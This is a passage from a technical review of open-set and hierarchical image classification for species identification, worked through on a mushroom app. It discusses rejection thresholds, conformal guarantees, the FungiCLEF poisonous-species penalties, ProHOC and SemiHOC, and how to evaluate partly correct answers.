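With 50 lookalikes, about one rejection in six is correct. The system also does little to protect the user, since lookalikes make up 4.4% of accepted photographs and would make up 5% if it rejected nothing. With 300 lookalikes, most rejections are correct, but more than a quarter of accepted photographs show an unknown species.

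The 82.4% is probably the share of known birds that softmax rejects when it catches 95% of unknown ones, the reverse of what the calculation assumes. For one score on aircraft, Chen and colleagues' default threshold rejects 11.6% of known images and accepts 88.0% of unknown ones. A looser threshold that rejects only 5% of known images must accept at least as many unknown ones, so the FPR95 would be at least 88.0% under the assumed definition, but they report 82.2%.

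The conclusion about rejections doesn't depend on this. At its default threshold on CUB, softmax rejects 23.8% of known birds and accepts 16.3% of unknown ones. Given 950 photographs of known birds and 50 of lookalikes, it would reject 226 known birds and 42 lookalikes, so about one rejection in six would again be correct.

A high AUROC can also be misleading when unknowns are rare. On the photographs from Barro Colorado, *CUBE* reports an AUROC of 96.1% but an AUPR of 38.8%. AUPR here appears to treat unknown images as the positives, so it reflects how many flagged images are unknown. Unknowns are evidently a small part of that test, because a baseline with an AUROC of 78.0% had an AUPR of 2.2%.

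### What default thresholds let through

Chen and colleagues also tested scores at their default thresholds but don't state the values. The table also includes EGUR-A at its own setting and CADRef, a score based on how an image's features differ from those of its predicted class. Each cell gives, in order, the share of known images rejected, the share of all unknown images accepted, and the share accepted among unknown images with a confidence of at least 0.9.

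| Score | CUB | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| CADRef | 7.7% / 51.5% / 80.0% | 11.6% / 88.0% / 98.8% |
| Energy | 14.5% / 31.8% / 62.2% | 22.1% / 76.9% / 98.2% |
| Softmax | 23.8% / 16.3% / 44.2% | 47.5% / 31.1% / 86.9% |
| ViM | 39.1% / 13.8% / 25.8% | 83.7% / 3.0% / 2.9% |
| EGUR-A | 41.1% / 11.6% / 19.8% | 69.8% / 8.8% / 7.1% |

For softmax on CUB, the 16.3% and 44.2% count the same accepted unknown birds. The system rejected some birds with a confidence of at least 0.9, so its threshold must be above 0.9, and every accepted bird must have exceeded it. About 37% of unknown birds reached 0.9, and the system accepted 44.2% of those, which is 16.3% of all unknown birds. A pipeline that sends only predictions below 0.9 to a person would therefore miss all of these errors. The average over all unknown birds obscures this risk because most of them never reached 0.9.

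The safer settings reject many more known images. With 950 known birds and 50 lookalikes, moving from softmax's default threshold to EGUR-A's setting would reject 164 more known birds and accept about two fewer lookalikes. The improvement is larger for high-confidence lookalikes, of which it would accept between three and four instead of eight. Whether this justifies 164 extra rejections depends on what happens after a rejection. Asking for a second photograph takes little effort, but if the system sends every rejected image to an expert, there may soon be more images than the experts can review.

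### What guaranteed rejection guarantees

Recent conformal methods offer different guarantees. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study sets of possible labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They prove that standard methods can fall below that probability when new classes appear. In one of their examples, half of the next images belong to new classes, so a method that lists only known labels includes the correct one at most half the time.

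Their remedy adds a "joker", a label that stands for any class not yet seen. A statistical test determines when the joker can be left out. For this test, they guarantee

P(the class is new and the joker is left out) ≤ u

where u is a chosen error budget. This limits the share of all images that are missed unknowns, not the share of unknown images missed. If 5% of photographs show new species and u is 5%, a system that never includes the joker meets the guarantee.

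Xie and colleagues' method also assumes that the labelled images, including those of new classes, come from the same stream as future ones. It is related to the Good–Turing estimate, which estimates the chance that the next image shows a new species as the share of images whose species appears only once. If 30 of 1,000 user photographs show species that appear only once, the estimate is 3%. A developer who collected hundreds of photographs of each of three chosen species would get an estimate of zero, however many other mushrooms users photograph. The method therefore suits a labelled sample of user photographs better than a curated training set.

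Other work limits the share of rejected images that belong to known categories, which was about five in six in the base-rate example. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives bounds on this share for outlier detection. A system can keep the share low by rejecting only the most unusual images and still miss many lookalikes. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes more generally that controlling false rejections in conformal tests often leaves little power to make correct ones.

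Mislabelled images can weaken these methods. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers among the held-out images usually make a test reject fewer known images than intended and miss more outliers. A few yellow stainers labelled as field mushrooms could have this effect by lowering θ. If the outliers look more typical than the known images, as lookalikes in the familiarity trap can, the test may reject more known images than the limit allows.

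Yamada and colleagues do limit the share of unknown images accepted, but need people to label images after release. Their system works as follows.

1. A person labels every image the system rejects, plus a random share q of the images it accepts.
2. The program counts each rejected unknown once and each unknown found among the sampled accepted images 1/q times.
3. It estimates the share of unknowns accepted and adds a margin for statistical error.
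4. It picks the lowest threshold at which the total stays within the limit.

For example, if q is 10% and people find 40 unknowns among the rejected images and 2 in the sample of accepted images, those 2 count as 20. The estimate is then 20/60, or 33%.

The guarantee requires a great deal of data and a mix of images that stays the same over time. With 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the formula for the margin requires roughly 27,000 labelled unknowns to certify an acceptance rate of 5%, even if none of them are accepted. The system starts by sending every image to a person. For a small mushroom app, the random checks are more realistic than the guarantee. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), an earlier version of the approach, also uses these checks to detect changes in the unknown images.

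### Field tests that weigh mistakes

Competitions have tested species identification on less tidy data for a decade. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (2025) describes a 2016 contest in which many test images showed none of the 1,000 training species, and some might not have shown plants at all.

FungiCLEF, an annual mushroom-identification competition, added explicit penalties for errors. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, by Picek, Šulc and colleagues, describes a training set of 1,604 species from a Danish app and test data from observations that users submitted in 2021. Experts verified the labels. In the validation and public test sets, roughly 30% of observations showed species absent from training. The last row of the base-rate table uses the same share, though not all of these unknown species were lookalikes.

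One of the four tracks set a penalty of 10 for accepting an unknown species, 1 for confusing two known ones and 0.1 for calling a known species "unknown". Under these penalties, even a label that is certain to be right if the species is known should be accepted only when the chance of an unknown species is below about 1%. A system that rejected everything would have averaged at most 0.1 per observation, whereas the winning team's penalty was 1.9, apparently also an average per observation. Picek and colleagues note that none of the teams that described their systems had tuned its decisions for every track. But the penalty for rejecting a known species was also too low, since an app that named nothing would have beaten every entrant.

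The FungiCLEF 2024 rules set a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for calling an edible species poisonous. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, by Picek, Šulc and Matas, reports that a different team won each of the three tracks, which scored classification, confusion between poisonous and edible species, and the two together. The best system therefore depended on the penalty for each mistake.

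In *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, the overall winners, Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, predicted the most likely poisonous species whenever its probability exceeded a set fraction of the highest probability. With a fraction of one tenth, the system would predict a death cap at 0.08 over a field mushroom at 0.60. On the validation data, this reduced the poisonous-confusion loss from 0.181 to 0.076, while the classification error rose only from 41.0% to 41.6%.

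Wolf and colleagues also used separate rejection thresholds for edible and poisonous species. They rejected a prediction when its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the species, exceeded 2.5 for edible species or 7 for poisonous ones. With 1,604 species, entropy calculated with the usual natural logarithm can't exceed 7.4, so the system would almost never reject a prediction of a poisonous species.

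That choice made sense under the competition's rules, which treated "unknown" as edible and set a penalty of 100 for labelling a poisonous mushroom "unknown". In a real app, "unknown" should mean "do not eat", so copying these thresholds would be a mistake. The 2025 competition moved to identifying rare species from few examples, according to *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (2025).

### A checklist for reviewers

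1. Ask for results at each level of likeness and for each unknown species.

2. Read the false acceptance rate beside the share of known images rejected and the share accepted with the right name.

3. Count confident mistakes separately, including confusions between known species. Use the confidence level above which the product acts without asking a person.

4. Ask what share of images in use will be unknown and where that estimate comes from. Recalculate the base-rate table for half and twice that share.

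5. Find out which images set the threshold. Known images should be new to the classifier, and any unknown species used for tuning should be absent from the test.

6. Ask for several training runs and the spread between them. *CUBE* gives a lead of 0.8 points over the best earlier method on local moths, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five runs. The threshold also needs checking on different samples of known images.

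7. Check that someone will inspect a random sample of accepted images after release. A rise in rejections may come from new species or merely from a new phone camera, while a lookalike that the system accepts doesn't raise the rejection rate at all. If 1% of accepted images are lookalikes, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

8. Ask what the developer will do when the checks find one. The plan should name who can raise the threshold or withdraw a species from the app, and how many errors of which kind would trigger either step.

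## Assigning a lookalike to its parent category instead of rejecting it

When a mushroom identifier recognises the genus but not the species, it can answer "an unknown species of Agaricus" instead of just "unknown". This requires a label tree. The correct answer for an image of a known class is still the class itself, while for an unknown class it is the lowest category in the tree that contains the class.

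A parent category is a useful answer when everything under it calls for the same action. An ecologist can send a moth identified only to genus to a specialist in that genus and still count it in a genus-level survey. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has never encountered a unicycle but can treat it as a slow-moving vehicle, as it does bicycles and mopeds.

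For someone deciding what to eat, the same kind of answer can be dangerous. Agaricus contains both the edible field mushroom and the poisonous yellow stainer, and a user may take "unknown Agaricus" to mean "nearly a field mushroom". Amanita contains both the death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom. Wallin and colleagues found that unseen Amanita species were among the easiest to place in the tree, so a method can be very accurate on a genus even when knowing the genus doesn't tell the user whether the mushroom is safe. A developer should therefore give each category the most cautious advice that any of its species needs, including species missing from the tree.

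### Stopping partway along the tree

The simplest method works with an ordinary species classifier. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) describes a rule that starts at the predicted species and moves up the taxonomy until the confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose the confidence in a genus is the sum of its species' probabilities, and the threshold is 0.9. The rule then labels a photograph with 0.50 for field mushroom and 0.45 for horse mushroom "Agaricus". That label is correct whether the mushroom is a new species of Agaricus or a known one that the classifier can't identify. But if the classifier gives a yellow stainer 0.995 for field mushroom, the rule stops at the species level and mislabels it.

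*Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed two ways to detect that a species is new. In the top-down method, each parent category has a classifier that chooses among its children. The classifier is trained to give all the children equal probability when an image comes from elsewhere in the tree. To classify an image, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the most likely child, stopping when the children's probabilities are too close to equal, as measured by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. For two children, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a divergence of 0.51, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the program would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

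Mistakes accumulate down the hierarchy, because a wrong choice near the root rules out every correct answer further down. The thresholds are also hard to set. Lee and colleagues tune each one using known classes from outside the parent category as stand-ins for unknown ones. For Agaricus, a stand-in might be a chanterelle, which is much easier to recognise as an outsider than a yellow stainer is, so the threshold will probably be too lenient for lookalikes.

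Their other method adds a virtual class, such as "unknown Agaricus", under every parent and uses one softmax for all known and virtual classes. The virtual classes have no images of their own, so Lee and colleagues tried two substitutes:

- **Relabelling** moves a random share of the training images up to their parent. Some field mushrooms become examples of "unknown Agaricus".
- **Leave-one-out** removes a category from the tree temporarily. With "field mushroom" gone, a photograph of one should score higher for "unknown Agaricus" than for horse mushroom or chanterelle. With all of Agaricus gone, it should score highest for the virtual class one level up.

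For a photograph of a field mushroom, leave-one-out training always removes either "field mushroom" or "unknown Agaricus", so it never compares the two. Training therefore doesn't determine which of them should score higher on a lookalike. Lee and colleagues adjust the balance after training by adding a constant to the scores of all virtual classes.

The tests used frozen features from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of unknown images assigned to the correct parent, with the constant set to keep accuracy on known images at 50%. The baseline, DARTS, is an older method that trades accuracy against how specific the answer is.

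| Method | ImageNet (1,000 known classes) | Animals (40 known) | CUB birds (150 known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, adapted | 10.9% | 36.8% | 40.4% |
| Relabelling | 15.3% | 45.7% | 38.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 15.7% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Top-down and leave-one-out combined | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.3% |

The combined method feeds the outputs of the top-down classifiers into the leave-one-out model. It performed best on all three datasets, but on birds it beat the baseline by only three points and still misclassified half of the known birds.

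### Scoring a whole path

In *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also place a classifier at each parent, but they multiply the probabilities along each path before choosing a species. Strong evidence further down can then outweigh a doubtful step near the root. After choosing the most probable species, the program retraces the path from the root and stops at the last category that meets a threshold set on known images.

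Suppose the path to field mushroom has a probability of 0.98 for the order, 0.90 for the family within it and 0.55 for the genus within that. The running products are 0.98, 0.882 and 0.485, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier stops at the family. The product falls with depth, which puts long branches at a disadvantage. With 0.95 at every step, a species three levels down gets 0.86 and one six levels down gets 0.74. Linderman and colleagues therefore also tried a separate threshold for each category.

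They also scored images by the entropy of the probabilities at each parent, using either the average or the minimum over the path. The minimum suits distant unknowns better than lookalikes, because an unseen sparrow still has low entropy at steps such as "animal" and "bird". With ImageNet's 1,000 classes divided into known and unknown, the minimum had an AUROC of only 53% to 61% on the closest unknowns, depending on the training loss, compared with 73% for the path probability and 74% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier.

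Their most quoted result, though much better, is weak evidence of how the system handles lookalikes. On a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the system gave the correct category for 73% of unknown images and 74% of known ones. But 15 of the 17 unknown classes came from large branches removed near the top of the tree, and only two were close relatives of known classes.

### An "unknown here" outcome at every parent

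ProHOC gives each parent category an extra outcome, "unknown here", and calculates a probability for every possible answer. Suppose the identifier now covers many more fungi, and a user photographs a mushroom whose family is in the tree but whose genus is not. The correct answer is "unknown here" at that family.

1. The order gets a probability of 0.98 and the family 0.90 within it, so the probability of reaching the family is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882.
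2. At the family, "unknown here" gets 0.6. The answer "unknown member of this family" therefore gets 0.882 × 0.6 = 0.529.
3. The genus Agaricus gets the other 0.4, and within it the field mushroom gets 0.8. The answer "field mushroom" gets 0.882 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.282.
4. Other answers within Agaricus share 0.071, and everything outside the family shares 0.118.

The system answers with the family. If "unknown here" had been 0.2 instead of 0.6, the family would have got 0.176 and the field mushroom 0.564. The outcome depends mostly on that number, and there are no images of unknown classes to train it on.

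Wallin and colleagues estimate it from networks trained separately at each level of the tree, so one network learns only orders, another only families, and so on. They expect an unseen species to look familiar to the genus network and unfamiliar to the species network. For a given parent, let S be the total probability that the network one level down gives to the parent's children. Let H be the entropy of those probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one. Then

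s = (1 − S) + H

P(unknown here) = s / (s + S)

The first part of s is the probability assigned to other parents' children, and the second is the uncertainty among this parent's own children. The table applies the formula to Agaricus for two invented photographs of yellow stainers.

| Species network: field mushroom, horse mushroom, chanterelle | 1 − S | H | Unknown Agaricus | Field mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
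| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.995, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The formula handles the first photograph well. In the second, the species network is confidently wrong, and "unknown here" almost disappears.

The entropy also depends on how many children a parent has. "Unknown here" gets 0.41 if the network divides its probability equally between two known species, and 0.75 if it divides it equally among 20. Large genera may therefore produce more "unknown" answers than small ones for reasons unrelated to new species.

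ProHOC chooses as its final answer the one with the fewest expected steps in the tree to the correct answer. Suppose field mushroom has a probability of 0.40, horse mushroom 0.35 and unknown Agaricus 0.25. Field mushroom is the most probable answer, but it would be 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95 steps off on average. "Unknown Agaricus" would be 0.75 steps off on average, so ProHOC chooses it.

Other methods divide probability over a tree differently. In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection via Fine-Grained Evidence Allocation*, Pyakurel and Yu (2024) aim to separate known and new classes by a margin of evidence. Their *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy for Fine-Grained Open-Set Detection* (2025) scores complete paths through the tree instead of placing a separate detector at each parent. *NEST* (2026), which addresses object detection, assigns unknown objects to broader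 groups and widens each group's range of features to leave room for unseen members.

### How to measure a partly correct answer

Accuracy is the share of answers that name the right place in the tree. Wallin and colleagues calculate it separately for each correct category and then average the results, so that categories with many photographs don't dominate. They do this for known and unknown images, then combine the two averages with equal weight. Without equal weighting, a system could score well by always naming a species, or by never naming one.

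Tree distance gives partial credit by counting the steps from the system's answer to the correct one. Calling a horse mushroom a field mushroom is an error of two steps, up to Agaricus and down again. Calling a yellow stainer a field mushroom is an error of only one step, because the correct answer is "unknown Agaricus". Calling a field mushroom "unknown Agaricus" is also an error of one step. A potentially poisonous mistake therefore scores the same as a cautious one, and better than confusing two edible species. Wallin and colleagues also report separately how far answers are too deep (overprediction) and too shallow (underprediction). A developer of a safety-critical system needs those figures more than the total distance.

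The ProHOC experiments used ResNet-50 networks on iNaturalist 2019 (721 known and 289 unknown species), aircraft variants (80 known and 20 unknown), and ImageNet (518 known and 80 unknown classes). Each cell gives accuracy on images of known classes, accuracy on images of unknown classes, and the average tree distance over both.

| Method | iNaturalist | Aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name a known class | 72.4% / 0% / 1.54 | 84.7% / 0% / 1.25 | 79.7% / 0% / 1.47 |
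| Linderman and colleagues | 68.1% / 8.4% / 1.28 | 77.9% / 14.4% / 0.94 | 76.8% / 7.8% / 1.28 |
| ProHOC without entropy | 66.1% / 18.0% / 1.06 | 80.1% / 17.1% / 0.83 | 67.8% / 19.2% / 1.27 |
| ProHOC | 57.7% / 35.6% / 0.94 | 78.0% / 22.7% / 0.81 | 62.5% / 30.3% / 1.21 |
| Told the correct level | 72.4% / 75.9% / 0.83 | 84.7% / 67.6% / 0.58 | 79.7% / 72.5% / 0.93 |

ProHOC has the best distance of the real methods on all three datasets, even though Wallin and colleagues tuned the older method's thresholds on the test images. On iNaturalist, ProHOC loses almost 15 points of accuracy on known species, but many of those errors are answers one or more levels too high in the hierarchy, which a user may not mind. The older method's accuracy on unknown images is 8% to 14% on these datasets, compared with the 73% that Linderman and colleagues reported on unknowns that were mostly distant from the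 known categories.

Networks trained on the labels for the correct level identified an unknown image's category at that level more often than species networks whose probabilities had been added up. The gain was 1.6 points on ImageNet, 2.9 on iNaturalist and 17.0 on aircraft. A developer who wants to place unseen species in a genus may therefore need a network trained on genus labels as well as one trained on species.

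### Learning from unlabelled photographs

A mushroom app soon collects far more photographs than anyone can label, and some will show unknown species. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) uses this kind of unlabelled collection to improve ProHOC. Its method, SemiHOC, needs only 10 to 50 labelled images per known class.

SemiHOC builds on pseudo-labelling, in which a model's own confident predictions become training labels. For images that ProHOC assigned to a parent category, however, higher confidence didn't mean higher accuracy. Many of the errors were too cautious, and in 40% of these cases ProHOC chose the parent of the correct category. SemiHOC therefore uses a less specific label, which indicates only that the image belongs somewhere under a category.

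1. A "teacher" model calculates ProHOC's probabilities for an unlabelled photograph. Suppose they are 0.50 for unknown Agaricus, 0.30 for field mushroom, 0.17 for horse mushroom and 0.03 for everything else.
2. The program adds up the probabilities under each category. No single answer is convincing, but Agaricus as a whole gets 0.97.
3. This exceeds the threshold of 0.95, so the photograph gets the label "somewhere in Agaricus".
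4. A "student" model trains on that label at the genus level and above. Its species network learns nothing from the photograph.
5. The teacher's parameters follow a moving average of the student's, and the cycle repeats.

As training continues, the model grows overconfident and gives unknown images increasingly specific labels, eventually labelling yellow stainers as field mushrooms. Wallin and colleagues noticed that the correct labels for a category mostly arrive early, and the wrong ones in a later wave. Their method, age-gating, tracks the number of new labels for each category and stops accepting them once the first wave has died down. Without age-gating, the model placed most unknown iNaturalist images too deep in the category tree. Adding it made the correct category the most common answer and left the errors split about evenly between too deep and too shallow.

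The table gives the average tree distance for unknown images, then for known and unknown images together. Both methods use frozen DINOv2 features, and the baseline trains only on the labelled images.

| Labelled images per class | iNaturalist 2019, baseline | SemiHOC | iNaturalist 2021 birds, baseline | SemiHOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.86 |
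| 20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.76 |

On iNaturalist 2019, SemiHOC with 20 labels per class slightly outperformed the same networks trained on every available label for the known species (0.69 against 0.71; lower is better). The gains were smaller on ImageNet classes, where the combined distance fell from 1.17 to 1.12 at 50 labels per class.

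The unlabelled collection contained the same unknown classes as the test, a limit that Wallin and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore apply to an app that keeps learning from its users' photographs, including many of yellow stainers. They don't show how well the app would handle a species that first appears after training.

### The last step is still open-set recognition

Assigning a lookalike to its parent category still requires the system to decide whether it belongs to one of the parent's known subcategories. To label a yellow stainer "unknown Agaricus", the system must detect that it is neither a field mushroom nor a horse mushroom, and this decision is hardest within a single genus.

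When Wallin and colleagues gave ProHOC the correct level of the hierarchy, it put 76% of unknown iNaturalist images in the right category. When it had to choose the level itself, the figure was 36%. On aircraft images, the figure fell from 68% to 23%. The networks can usually identify the group an unknown image belongs to, but the system often fails to stop there.

A further test on aircraft measured ProHOC's decisions at individual parent categories. Among images that belonged under a category, it correctly labelled 52% of the unknown ones "unknown here" but wrongly gave 15% of the known ones the same label. Images from outside the tree were much easier to detect. With an "unknown" outcome added at the root, the aircraft system recognised between 78% and 94% of the images from three unrelated datasets as unknown.

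A better encoder helps only partly. With frozen DINOv2 features, accuracy on unknown iNaturalist images rose from 36% to 50%, but accuracy when the correct level is given also rose, to 86%. On aircraft, accuracy on unknown images doubled to 45% while accuracy on known ones fell from 78% to 56%, so their average did not change. Wallin and colleagues also point out that DINOv2's pretraining data included all the test datasets.

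Vision-language models that name species freely also identify an animal's order more reliably than its species. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), accuracy rose from 37–44% for species to 77–80% for orders. The models identified one deer species correctly only 3.1% of the time because they confused it with another deer of the same genus. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark of known and novel insects, calls this kind of error "taxonomic overreach", meaning that the model names a species when the picture supports only a higher category.

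Training on images of the lookalikes helps more than any of these calculation methods, even when nobody can name the species. *Arbor* tested classes whose training images were labelled only with the parent category, such as photographs of yellow stainers marked "Agaricus". It assigned 76% of images from these classes to the correct parent on CUB, 83% on aircraft and 85% on cars. The virtual classes of Lee and colleagues, trained on the same labels, reached 45%, 57% and 68%. These figures aren't comparable with ProHOC's, because ProHOC had no images of the unknown classes. They do suggest that it is worth having an expert sort lookalikes by genus when identifying the species would take too long.

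### Trees that do not match appearance

A system can place an unseen class in the right category only if the class looks like the category's known members. ProHOC's predictions for unseen songbirds, its easiest category, were on average 0.34 steps from the correct answer, while those for unseen game equipment, its hardest, were 4.22 steps away. In one hard case, the unseen aircraft was a large passenger plane, but the known aircraft from the same manufacturer were small. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (2025) gives the example of a penguin, which belongs with the sparrow under "bird" but lacks the typical shape. The paper's method learns how strongly each class should depend on its parent.

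Wallin and colleagues want siblings in the tree to share visible features, similar classes to be close together, and each parent to have enough children to show what they have in common. The WordNet-based tree they started from met none of these criteria. For example, it grouped analogue and digital clocks together and placed laptops nine steps from computer keyboards. They moved or removed categories until 66 of the 234 parent categories remained, and dropped ten classes, such as umbrellas, that didn't fit anywhere. Their ImageNet results therefore come from a tree already adapted to the task.

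The tree can instead come from a classifier's own weights, but Linderman and colleagues found no clear benefit when they compared one such tree with two WordNet trees. Few of the unknown classes in their test were closely related to the known ones, so the test doesn't show whether such a tree would help with lookalikes.

The false chanterelle is a problem for the mushroom identifier because it looks like a chanterelle but belongs to a different order. The correct answer in a biological tree is several levels above the chanterelles, but the system will probably answer "chanterelle" or "unknown chanterelle". A developer could add a category for "chanterelles and mushrooms that look like them". If the system placed a mushroom there without naming its species, it would advise the user not to eat it. The category isn't a biological group, but its members look alike and the advice is right for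 all of them.
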